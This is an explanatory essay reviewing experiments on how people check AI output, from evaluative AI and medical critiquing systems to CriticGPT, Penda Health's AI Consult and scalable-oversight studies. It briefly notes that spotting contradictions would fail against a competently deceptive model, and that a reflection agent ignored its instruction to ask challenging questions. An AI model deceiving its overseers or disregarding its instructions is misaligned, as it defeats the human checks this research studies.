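An AI that had missed the kidney result would ask the metformin doctor about something else, such as "Did the patient have stomach trouble on the old dose?" The question is reasonable, but a doctor could answer it carefully and still send the overdose. It might even do harm by making the doctor feel that the dose had been considered. To test this, researchers would need to include items where the AI asks about the wrong fault or asks a challenging question about sound work.

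The material also matters. Each statement in the study contained a claim and the reason offered for it, so people could judge its validity from what was on the screen. A draft reply to a patient may contain a dozen claims, most of them right, and the decisive fact may be somewhere else in the record. The doctor also has to decide whether the advice is true and safe, which is a different task from judging whether a conclusion follows from a premise. And people often judge an argument on a divisive issue by whether they like its conclusion. A question that directs attention to the logic could correct that habit, but doctors seldom overlook a dose because of political loyalty.

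One argument for asking questions is that people who are given answers may lose the ability to reason for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. They discussed the items with GPT-4o, an older model that the researchers had instructed to persuade them of the right answer. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average during these sessions. But when they judged new items without help straight after a session, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start.

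This result is worrying for anyone who gives answers, but it is mixed. People's unaided accuracy *before* each session did not change significantly over the month, so they may have learned little without getting worse at the task in general. The study also did not test a chatbot that asked questions. As in the earlier experiment, the test did not include the AI's errors. The researchers removed the six news items, out of 55, that the AI had misclassified.

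### Evidence for and against every option

Experiments on evaluative AI bear more directly on AI errors because they include cases where the AI is wrong. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 lay people estimated whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three price bands. The AI was a simple statistical classifier, not a language model, and it was wrong on six of the 12 houses.

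The evidence took the form of a weight for each feature x and each price band h:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

If a feature is three times as common among low-priced houses as among the others, its weight for "low" is log 3, or about 1.1, and it counts as evidence for that band. A feature that is less common among low-priced houses has a negative weight and counts as evidence against the band. Assuming the features are independent, the weights for a band can be added.

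One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it, and another saw only that evidence. The evaluative AI group saw the evidence about all three bands but no prediction. For d′ in the table, any choice that differed from the model's prediction counts as a flag. The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, so lower is better.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for one band, prediction hidden | Evaluative AI |
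|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Evaluative AI reduced over-reliance by about 20 points and increased under-reliance by about 7. People's d′ was more than twice as high as with a prediction, so they had not merely become more suspicious. Hiding the answer does not seem to achieve this by itself, because participants in the middle column resisted wrong predictions about as well but rejected many more right ones. Seeing evidence about the alternatives seems to have made the difference. All three groups took about the same time, 18 minutes.

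This is the best experimental support for the view, but it depends heavily on the model being wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, the group that saw predictions would choose the right price band more often than the evaluative AI group once the model was right in about 76% of cases. Even that threshold favors evaluative AI, because it assumes that everyone who rejects a wrong prediction chooses the right band rather than the other wrong one. People might behave differently if they could see that a model was usually right, but the calculation shows why a method that reduces over-reliance does not necessarily reduce total errors.

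The evidence can also reveal the model's recommendation. Le and colleagues used equal numbers of houses in each price band, so anyone could work out the model's prediction by adding up the evidence and finding the band with the highest total weight. For one house that belonged in the high band, all the evidence about "medium" was favourable and there was strong evidence against "high". Le and colleagues report that all participants chose medium.

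*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany saw 20 characteristics of a person, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Each participant judged four people, whom the researcher drew from a set of 20 people. The AI was again a simple statistical model, and it was right about 15 of those 20 people.

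| Help received | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI, evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average Brier score, not far from the 0.25 that people would get by always answering 50%, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). Each person made only four estimates, so individual scores were noisy. The experiment therefore can't establish that evaluative AI did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

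The study also casts doubt on the idea that people reason more when the AI withholds its conclusion. When asked afterwards how they had decided, participants without AI mentioned 3.1 of the person's characteristics on average. The evaluative AI group mentioned 1.6, slightly fewer than the 2.0 in the group that received only a recommendation. Kornowicz suggests that people may have left some of the thinking to the AI, whichever form of help it gave. This evidence is indirect, because people do not always list everything they considered.

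Differences in design might explain why the two experiments disagree. Kornowicz put the evidence behind buttons, to give people the control Miller recommends, and only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened both sides every time. Le and colleagues showed everyone the evidence. The income task also had only two possible outcomes, which leaves little for evaluative AI to add, because evidence that someone earns more than the median is also evidence against the alternative. With three price bands or seven skin conditions, people can learn more from seeing the options side by side.

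Neither experiment closely matches an expert checking a language model's draft. The participants were lay people, while Miller had experts in mind. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that applies the approach to skin-cancer images, but building the tool does not show that dermatologists catch more errors with it. In the house and income tasks, the person could also see every fact the model used, with nothing like a kidney result further down the record to find.

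A language model might do better in that situation than these experiments suggest. An AI told to find evidence *against* 1,000 mg could come across a blood test that it ignored when writing the reply. It could also invent a reason, or find none and leave the doctor more confident in the overdose. Interest in the approach has continued despite the mixed results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) names evaluative AI as a leading example of ways to make users consider the evidence for themselves.

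### Provocations and whether AI asks hard questions

Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of Sarkar's idea in *It makes you think*. They asked 24 people to draw up a shortlist with AI help, either of charities applying for grants or of films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the options. Half of the participants also saw a "provocation" next to each suggestion, a critique of at most two sentences. For example, the suggestion to favour specific proposals came with a warning that a detailed proposal does not guarantee success.

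Provocations had no statistically significant effect on any of the main quantitative measures, which included how often people reflected aloud and how much they trusted the system. Shortlists varied more from person to person with provocations, but with six people in each group this could be chance. The median similarity between two people's lists, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.47 to 0.30 for charities and from 0.77 to 0.55 for films.

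The case for provocations therefore rests on what participants said. Drosos and colleagues found signs of critical thinking in those comments, and reported that the effect depended on factors such as the urgency of the task, the person's expertise and whether they could act on the criticism. The researchers acknowledged that their interest in critical thinking might bias them, so they discarded many of their initial interpretations. The larger limitation is that they told participants there was no correct shortlist. More varied lists may be desirable in creative work, but in the metformin case more varied doses would be a bad sign.

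Other studies of AI-generated questions have measured people's attitudes. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw such questions about an AI's suggestions trusted the system less afterwards (p = 0.032) and found it less complex (p = 0.008), but their rating of its accuracy barely changed. Lower trust might make someone check a wrong suggestion or reject a right one. Microsoft recommends AI-framed questioning as a possible remedy for over-reliance, but warns that such remedies can backfire and advises designers to test them with actual users.

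An AI may not even ask the questions its designers want. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined conversations from a randomised trial of an AI agent that guided people through personal reflection. The agent's instructions called for gently challenging questions, but it almost never asked any. It did follow the instruction to get a decision at each step, and people who faced more of these demands had more doubts at the end. People who answered the same decision questions in a written journal did not show this harm, which suggests that the pressure came from the agent's repeated asking. The link between demands and doubt is a correlation, and personal reflection differs greatly from checking a prescription. Still, a hospital that wanted an AI to question its doctors would have to read the conversations to see whether it did.

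## The case for having AI criticise work already done

A hospital could also let doctors write their own replies and have the AI comment only when it detects a fault. In the metformin case, a doctor who had chosen a safe dose would see no comment and lose no time.

This arrangement directs the doctor's attention to the few replies where something may be wrong, instead of spreading it over every draft. The doctor has also already worked through the case, so they can weigh the comment against their own view. That benefit largely disappears if another AI wrote the reply, because the doctor then reads both the draft and the criticism without having formed a view. The medical systems that introduced the idea criticised people's work, while much of the research on language models is about criticism of AI output.

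### Why the builders of medical systems moved to critiquing

Perry Miller, a doctor and computer scientist at Yale (not the Miller who proposed evaluative AI), built a program called ATTENDING in the early 1980s to comment on plans for anaesthesia. The anaesthetist entered details about the patient and the operation, then a plan for sedation, the breathing tube and the anaesthetic. ATTENDING stored the possible plans as a network in which each step had a list of risks for different kinds of patient. It traced the anaesthetist's path through the network, searched for paths with fewer risks, and wrote up the comparison in a few paragraphs of English.

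*Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) describes a man with severe asthma and possibly a low blood volume. The anaesthetist proposes to put him to sleep with thiopental. ATTENDING's critique lists airway spasm and a fall in blood pressure as possible risks of thiopental. It adds that ketamine would help to avoid both, but leaves the choice to the anaesthetist.

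Miller's case for critiquing was more about getting doctors to accept the advice than about catching errors. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, argued that critiquing had social, medical and legal advantages over programs that in effect tell a doctor how to practise. *ATTENDING*, an article on the same system, predicted that doctors might find it more acceptable. Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, a dissertation proposal from the University of Pennsylvania, explains that anaesthetists often have several reasonable options, and that the best one can depend on their own experience or on patient details that are hard to put into a program. A program that announces the right plan may annoy doctors until they stop using it, and may also encourage automation bias.

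Doctors complained about having to justify themselves every time they overrode ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that recommended cancer treatment according to set protocols. Their complaints led to a new version, which Langlotz and Shortliffe described in *Adapting a consultation system to critique user plans* (1983). It still worked out its own treatment plan, but hid it until the doctor had entered theirs. It then compared the two plans step by step, listed the significant differences and explained its reasoning on any that the doctor asked about.

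*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defence research agency, adds that people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than criticism from a colleague, because it stays private. The review also distinguishes differential critics from analytical ones. A differential critic, such as ONCOCIN, solves the problem itself and reports where the user's solution differs. An analytical critic checks the user's solution against rules and may have no solution of its own. Gertner mentions a kitchen-design program that could flag a layout for breaking a safety standard without determining where the stove should go.

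The distinction matters because a differential critic relies on its own answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the AI has overlooked the kidney result and chosen 1,000 mg. If the doctor also writes 1,000 mg, the AI will not comment. If the doctor writes the correct dose, 500 mg, the AI may object that it is too low. An analytical critic with a rule about kidney function would flag the overdose whatever dose it would have chosen itself, but it could not catch an error that its rules did not cover.

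ATTENDING discussed the strengths of a plan as well as its risks, so it had something to report even when the plan was sound. Gertner wanted a critic for TraumAID, a program that planned the care of patients with severe injuries, to comment only on significant problems, because a surgeon treating a gunshot wound has no time to read about trivial differences. Expert judges compared TraumAID's plans with the care that 97 patients had actually received, and rated the care unacceptable in 14 cases and the plans unacceptable in only 4, although it is easier to produce an acceptable plan on paper than to provide acceptable care in an emergency room. Gertner still favoured a critic over simply showing surgeons the plan, on the grounds that doctors won't give up their own decision-making to follow a computer and don't need its plan unless something is wrong with theirs.

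A critic that comments only on faults can do harm by missing one, because the user may assume that anything it doesn't comment on is correct. The medical students who prescribed with faulty software, for instance, made more omission errors than they did without software. HyperCritic, a program that reviewed the records of patients with high blood pressure, had this weakness. Its developer compared it with eight doctors who had read the same records. Its comments agreed well with the doctors' opinions, but it made fewer comments and missed several kinds of problem that the doctors had raised, so in signal detection terms it had a high cut-off.

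Rennels and Miller describe the anaesthesia and intensive-care programs as research prototypes, none of which was in clinical use. Few studies had tested whether critiques reduce errors before a group at Ohio State University ran an experiment with blood-bank staff.

### The blood-bank experiment

Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. A mistake could lead to the patient receiving incompatible blood. The technologist tests the blood against a panel of known cells and uses the pattern of reactions to rule antibodies in or out. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) reported an experiment on a program that monitored technologists as they did this on a computer and commented when their reasoning appeared to go wrong. The researchers published a fuller account in 1999.

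One group of technologists solved four cases with AIDA's critiques, and a control group solved the same four without decision support. The group with critiques made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across the four cases (p < 0.000005).

The experimenters deliberately included a case that AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover. The technologists with critiques tended to do better on that case too, but the evidence was only a trend, so this could have been chance. Even the absence of harm would be notable, since people using systems that do part of the reasoning for them often fail to recover when that reasoning is faulty. Guerlain and colleagues attribute the difference to AIDA's users solving the case themselves and getting feedback on what they are doing at that moment, which lets the program detect their errors and gives them a basis for judging its comments.

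The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. No group received AIDA's conclusions as finished answers, so the contrast with other systems relies on studies that used different tasks. A single difficult case is also weak support for a general claim about how people handle an incompetent critic. The result for all four cases is much firmer. It comes from practitioners doing a realistic version of their own job, and it is good evidence that critiques can reduce experts' errors compared with no help.

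### Critiques written by language models

AIDA's developers had to encode the rules of antibody identification by hand, but language models can comment on almost any text, including the output of other models. This is why researchers in scalable oversight took up the idea of having AI criticise work. If people can't find the faults in an AI's work unaided, another AI might point them out.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a language model on human-written critiques, then had evaluators look for flaws in short summaries of a passage. Evaluators who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques helped evaluators find flaws that occurred naturally in summaries by people and by models, as well as flaws that people had planted to mislead the reader.

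Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary summary contains, so the number evaluators found doesn't show what share they caught. Some of the extra flaws they found may have been minor. The experiment also had no group with a generic list of things to check in a summary. Such a list might have led evaluators to go back to the passage and produced some of the same gain.

The study also found that even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. A model could sometimes tell a good answer from a bad one without describing what was wrong with the bad one, so a person relying on written critiques would not learn of the fault. The model was from the GPT-3 generation and is now outdated, so neither the size of this gap nor the 50% figure describes current systems.

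In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a later model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. So that they would know where the bugs were, they paid programmers to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human contractors paid to review the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

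CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The researchers could adjust how many by generating several candidate critiques of the same code and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = r + λn

Here r is a rating from another model trained to predict which critiques people would prefer, and n is the number of places in the code that the critique highlights as faulty. The researchers set λ, which determines how much each highlight adds to the score. In an invented example, one critique has two highlights and a rating of 1.0, while a second has five highlights and a rating of 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the first critique scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the second scores higher, at 1.9 to 1.6, despite its lower rating.

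A higher λ produces critiques that catch more real bugs but also contain more invented bugs and petty complaints. Raising it resembles lowering a reviewer's threshold for reporting a problem. The right setting depends on the purpose. A company might accept many false alarms when checking software for a medical pump, but very few when checking a throwaway prototype.

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors review code with the help of CriticGPT's comments. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, a better balance than the model could reach alone at any setting of λ. The people therefore helped mainly by removing bugs that CriticGPT had invented. Code may be unusually suited to this, because a programmer can often run a test to see whether a reported bug is real. A doctor who reads that a dose is too high may have to check the patient's record and the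 current guidance.

As with Saunders's experiment, the numbers of bugs caught and invented come from an older model. A current model would presumably catch more and invent fewer, and the contractors might then have less to filter out. The trade-off between catching more bugs and inventing more remains, because any critic that is sometimes unsure needs some threshold for commenting.

AI reviewers have since become ordinary tools in software companies. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2025) studied one at Beko, a Turkish maker of household appliances. The data covered 4,335 proposed code changes, of which the AI reviewed 1,568. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, and most of those surveyed noticed a minor improvement in code quality. However, the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though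 the trend varied between projects.

These figures suggest developers found many of the comments worth a response, but don't measure how many bugs the AI caught or missed. A resolved comment could be about a variable's name or a security hole. People who start from an AI's review may also look only at the places it mentions, so a long list of small complaints could draw their attention away from a serious bug elsewhere.

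### What people do with a critique

A critique corrects nothing unless the person acts on it. How much it helps therefore depends on the person's responses to right and wrong criticism as well as on the critic's accuracy. Let e be the share of the person's work that contains a fault. The critic flags a share q of the faulty work and objects to a share f of the sound work. The person makes the right correction after a share a of the justified objections, and spoils sound work after a share b of the unjustified ones. The share of work with a fault afterwards is

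e(1 − qa) + (1 − e)fb

Suppose that 10 of a doctor's 100 replies contain a fault, and that the AI flags 8 of those 10 and objects to 9 of the 90 sound replies. These invented figures describe a fairly good critic, but the results vary a great deal with the doctor:

| Doctor's response to criticism | a | b | Faults corrected | Faults introduced | Faulty replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
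| Gives in to every objection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Usually tells right objections from wrong | 0.80 | 0.20 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Seldom changes anything | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 8.9 |

A doctor who accepts every objection ends up with more faulty replies than before, because the critic invents faults in some sound replies, and sound replies are much more common than faulty ones. One who rarely changes a reply avoids this problem but gets little benefit from the critic.

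Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, provide some evidence on how experts respond. They built an AI judge on Gemini 3 Flash, a small model from Google, to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on matters such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's score and reasons beside each of their ratings, recorded how far they agreed with the AI, and could change their rating. This procedure is close to a critique, although the AI scored everything and did not single out any ratings as wrong. It also resembles the use of AI as a second reader in radiology.

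The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. The experts disagreed with the AI 44% of the time when its score was a planted error and 10% of the time when its score was right. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, so they could tell right scores from wrong ones to a useful extent, and a c of about 0.7, so they were reluctant to disagree. They noticed 55% of planted errors that were four points out, but only 29% of those two points out.

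Participants recognised 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. If that difference is real, people may find an unjustified complaint harder to reject than unjustified praise, which would weaken the case for AI critiques. However, the study had only 9 planted errors that were too generous and 17 that were too harsh.

The experts changed their own ratings on 21% of occasions when the AI's score was a planted error and on 17% when it was right. Dong and colleagues interpret this as detection without revision, meaning experts often recognised a faulty AI score but left their own rating alone. But in this design, leaving a rating alone was often the correct response to a planted error, because the error was in the AI's score and the expert had already formed a judgement without it. Going by the study's figures, experts moved towards a planted error on only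 about 11 of 312 occasions. This fits the claim that people who have done the work themselves are hard to mislead.

The experts seldom changed their scores where the AI was *right*, and this is more of a problem for critiquing. On the scores that the researchers had left unaltered, the experts' average error fell only from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores and reasons. The AI's own average error across all its original scores was 0.55, so the experts would apparently have done better to copy it. Of the doctors in the table, they were closest to the one who seldom changes anything.

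It is less clear whether the experts should have changed their ratings more. A single researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, which probably favoured the AI. Against a consensus of the experts' first ratings, the AI's average error was 0.85 and the median expert's was 0.87, so an expert had little reason to defer to the AI. That comparison probably favours the experts, because the consensus included their own ratings. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

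In one case from the study, a video on cell division said that DNA is copied in the first phase of meiosis, although this happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. Someone without the relevant knowledge would be unlikely to find this error alone, but once the AI had pointed it out, they could confirm it in a textbook within a minute, just as a route already drawn through Fok and Weld's maze is easy to check.

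### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

The largest test of AI critiquing in real work comes from Penda Health, which runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda first introduced a language model called AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians could ask it for feedback on the visit in progress. Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases and saw some improvements in care after clinicians received the feedback. But clinicians had to request it, and those who have overlooked something often don't suspect that they need help.

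Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background. It checks the record at set points in the visit, such as after the clinician has entered the vital signs and main complaint, and after the history and physical examination. A green signal means the AI has found no concern. Yellow marks advice that the clinician may read, and red marks a possible safety problem that the clinician has to look at before going on. Penda wanted to cover every visit without adding to the clinician's mental load.

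Penda and OpenAI compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the AI Consult tool and others did not. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool used GPT-4o, which current models have far surpassed, so a newer one might catch more of the remaining errors.

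This is stronger evidence for critiques than a count of flaws noticed, because the doctors judged the care patients had received by the end of the visit. The result therefore includes any harm from faults the AI invented and any good advice clinicians ignored. The study attributes the improvement partly to Penda's active effort to get clinicians to use the tool, which suggests that having it on the screen was not enough.

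The doctors rated care from the clinical records, and AI Consult commented on documentation as well as decisions, so some of the apparent improvement could be better note-taking. PATH, a global health organisation, has since undertaken a randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda's clinics to test its effect on patients' health.

The study also compared clinicians who had AI Consult only with clinicians who didn't. No group received the model's diagnosis at the start of the visit, or a fixed list of checks at the same points in the record. A reminder to look again after the examination might have helped clinicians catch some of the same errors without any judgement from the AI about what was wrong.

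## Why a list of checks may change little once the answer is known

A checklist can only help people who look with an open mind and can judge what they find. Sceptics doubt that it makes people much more open-minded or better able to judge once an AI has given its answer. People who don't know the subject can't tell whether a check has passed, so they fall back on the AI's conclusion. Those who know enough may still show confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what they already believe.

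Confirmation bias and automation bias need different remedies. In automation bias, a person relies on the AI's answer instead of searching for evidence, so a list that prompts a search should help. A person with confirmation bias is already searching, and a list may only give them more places to find support for the answer, such as the old metformin prescription.

### Six questions beside GPT-4's answer

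*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a direct test. In it, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The law and surgery questions came from published study materials, so the researchers reworded them to stop participants from finding the answers by pasting the questions into a search engine.

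For each question, participants used a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They did this again after reading GPT-4's worked answer, and a third time after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

A random half of the participants also saw six research questions below each answer. GPT-4 wrote these too, from a prompt which warned that the answer might be false and might overlook something important. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the same paper, includes one of the lists. Participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed by one word. The list included looking up both words, which was marked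 as high priority, and checking the phrase for "at the funeral", which was the same in both options and so could not help anyone choose. The items were phrased as questions, but people could look most of them up one by one, so they worked much like a checklist.

The list did not help. The table gives the share of questions people got right and the final probability they gave the right option, converted from the paper's average log-odds.

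| | Accuracy with list | Accuracy without | Probability on right option, with list | Probability on right option, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 people | 0.73 | 0.74 | 76% | 79% |
| First wave (67 people) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 74% | 79% |
| Second wave (39 people) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 79% | 78% |

The overall difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.19). The 95% confidence interval for the list's effect runs from roughly −3 to +1 percentage points, so these lists are unlikely to help much, at least for these people and these questions. The set had only 12 wrong answers, so a different batch of errors might have given a different result. Copying GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%, slightly more than either group scored after about 16 hours of research per person.

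The probabilities carry more information than a count of right answers. In a planned analysis of them, both groups put more probability on the right option by the end, but the list group gained slightly less (odds ratio 0.85, p = 0.010). An exploratory analysis suggests that this difference came from the cases where GPT-4 was right, in which the list group moved less far towards its answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved equally far towards its answer. The list therefore made people a little more doubtful of good answers without making them more doubtful of bad ones.

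In the first wave, the list group did significantly worse on accuracy (p = 0.027) and on both probability-based measures. The researchers paid these participants a flat $17.50 per question and told them to spend any spare time verifying claims in the AI's answer. In the second wave, they added $15 for each right answer and let people stop once they felt sure, and the list group no longer did worse. The money may have made people more careful, or the new instructions may have stopped them from working through the list mechanically. It could also be chance, since the second wave was small and the difference between the waves is not clearly significant. Recchia and colleagues did not plan to compare the waves, so the harm in the first is a weaker finding than the overall lack of benefit.

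### How good the lists were

A list of poor items would fail even if checklists worked well in general. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the researchers asked experts which of the listed items were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. The experts chose 28 of 72 (39%), including 10 of 18 in surgery but only 4 of 18 in Lojban.

Each of the 12 lists had at least one helpful item, so everyone in the list group had a pointer towards the error. GPT-4 had marked 22 of the 28 helpful items as high priority, and on average 55% of the items with that label were helpful. Someone who followed only the high-priority items would have skipped most of the unhelpful ones and few of the helpful ones. But 20 minutes leaves little more than three minutes for each of six items, and Recchia and colleagues note that many items would have taken much longer to research properly.

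A sceptic can point out that a helpful item was on the page every time and did no detectable good. A supporter of checklists can reply that the experts judged such items only *likely* to help, and that the other 61% of items used up the time. The supporter's reply seems reasonable. The experiment is good evidence against adding six questions from a 2023 model to that model's own answer, but much weaker evidence against a short list written by someone who knows where such answers usually go wrong. Current models could probably write better items, though their remaining mistakes would presumably be harder for a lay person to find.

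The participants were also mostly lay people. Of the 116, including ten who worked without any AI, 16 had professional experience in medicine, ten had some in law, and three had learned an artificial language. One participant concluded that a court would admit a piece of hearsay evidence because it seemed to meet several exceptions to the rule against hearsay. The participant had looked up relevant information but could not apply it. A lawyer with the same list might have seen the mistake, just as a doctor who opens last week's kidney result knows what it means for the dose. Recchia and colleagues accept that confirmation bias may be weaker when the judges are experts, though the doctors in Biro's study still missed most of the errors in AI drafts.

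### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it. After 20 minutes of research they became more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. This happened with and without the list. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but on average checking a wrong answer left them further from the truth.

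The participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Many took a failure to find anything against the answer as evidence for it. One, who had used all the prompts on the list, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and felt bound to conclude that the AI was right. Another researched each item to see whether the result agreed with the AI, reasoning that a single disagreement would expose a wrong answer. All the results agreed with the AI, even though its answer was wrong.

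The flaw in that method is that a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. What matters about a check is how much *less* often it would come out well if the answer were wrong. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(check passes | answer right) / P(check passes | answer wrong)

In an invented example, an AI is right three times out of four, so the odds that its answer is right start at 3 to 1. Each of six checks passes 95% of the time when the answer is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. If the checks are independent and all six pass, the odds rise only to about 4.1 to 1, or from a 75% probability to 81%. A person who doubled the odds at each pass would end up at 192 to 1, or more than 99%.

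A single check that right answers pass 95% of the time and wrong ones pass 20% of the time changes the probability that the answer is right far more. That probability rises to 93% if the check passes and drops to 16% if it fails. In the metformin case, comparing the dose with last week's kidney result is a check of this kind, while confirming the old prescription is one of the weak ones.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to treat the whole rise in confidence as bias. Someone who searches honestly and finds nothing wrong should become somewhat more confident, even though the answer will sometimes be wrong. The easiest web pages to find may also have been misleading on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. To measure the bias, researchers would have to compare these participants with similar people who researched the same questions without seeing the answer. Recchia and colleagues are more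 cautious than their title, and write that exposure to the answer "appeared to induce" confirmation bias. Even if the bias was small, the practical problem remains, because the research did not correct the errors and participants were more confident after doing it.

### Questioning the AI directly

The same team had tried a different remedy in a preliminary study. Each of 192 people recruited online discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5, an even older model, and could not search the web. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered one of each person's four incorrectly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, which is close to Miller's idea of giving evidence on every side.

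The model alone scored 75%. People who only talked to it scored 69%, which was significantly worse (p = 0.003). People who had also read both arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. But the planned comparison between the two groups of people found no significant benefit from reading the arguments.

In the study by Recchia and colleagues, each of the 192 participants had one question that the model originally answered wrongly. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases (37.5%), whereas guessing would have got half of them right. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to arguing for the right option. In 40, the participant either noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from what it said. Skilful questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the 192 wrong answers. The researchers warn that looking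 for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

In these cases, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), with no matching loss when it was right. This agrees with the house-price experiment, where evidence about every price band helped people resist wrong predictions. It also counts against the strongest sceptical view, that nothing added to an answer makes any difference. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the group that read both arguments gave less accurate final probabilities overall. An argument for the other option also gives people a reason to think the AI is wrong, which they would have to find for themselves if given a research question.

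The poor results were surprising because an influential earlier experiment had gone well. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), lay people answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model from Anthropic. On exam questions from many subjects, people working alone scored 57%, the model scored 66% at its best, and people with the model scored 75%. Participants described cross-examining the model, for example by asking about each option separately and restarting the chat in between. The experiment seemed to show that people could get reliable answers from an unreliable system by questioning it well.

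Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to right answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong ones (p = 0.013). A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with 3.6 messages against 5.8. People who restarted the chat also did worse. One might expect the opposite if cross-examination had produced the gains. The researchers suggest that participants often simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise went with the model.

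A rough calculation shows that this rule could account for nearly all of the improvement. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Working alone, they score

k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 57% gives k = 0.43. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right with probability a, they score

k + (1 − k)a

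The model got 57% of the exam questions right when asked directly. The formula then gives 76%, and the participants actually scored 75%. The model was probably worse on the questions that people found hard, which makes the estimate a little too high, so questioning the model's reasoning may have helped somewhat. But participants could have scored 75% without detecting any errors that way.

Under this rule, the advantage over the model alone is k(1 − a), which shrinks as the model's accuracy, a, rises. If k is 0.43 and the model is right 95% of the time, the advantage is about two percentage points, and it is smaller if the model already has the same information as the person.

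Difficulty could also explain the link between long conversations and wrong answers. People surely ask more about questions they find difficult, and they could get those wrong more often even if asking helped. The reanalysis therefore weakens the evidence for cross-examination but doesn't show that it is useless. The original experiment was also small. Bowman and colleagues counted only four participants per task, after excluding one from each who had done far better than the others without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question.

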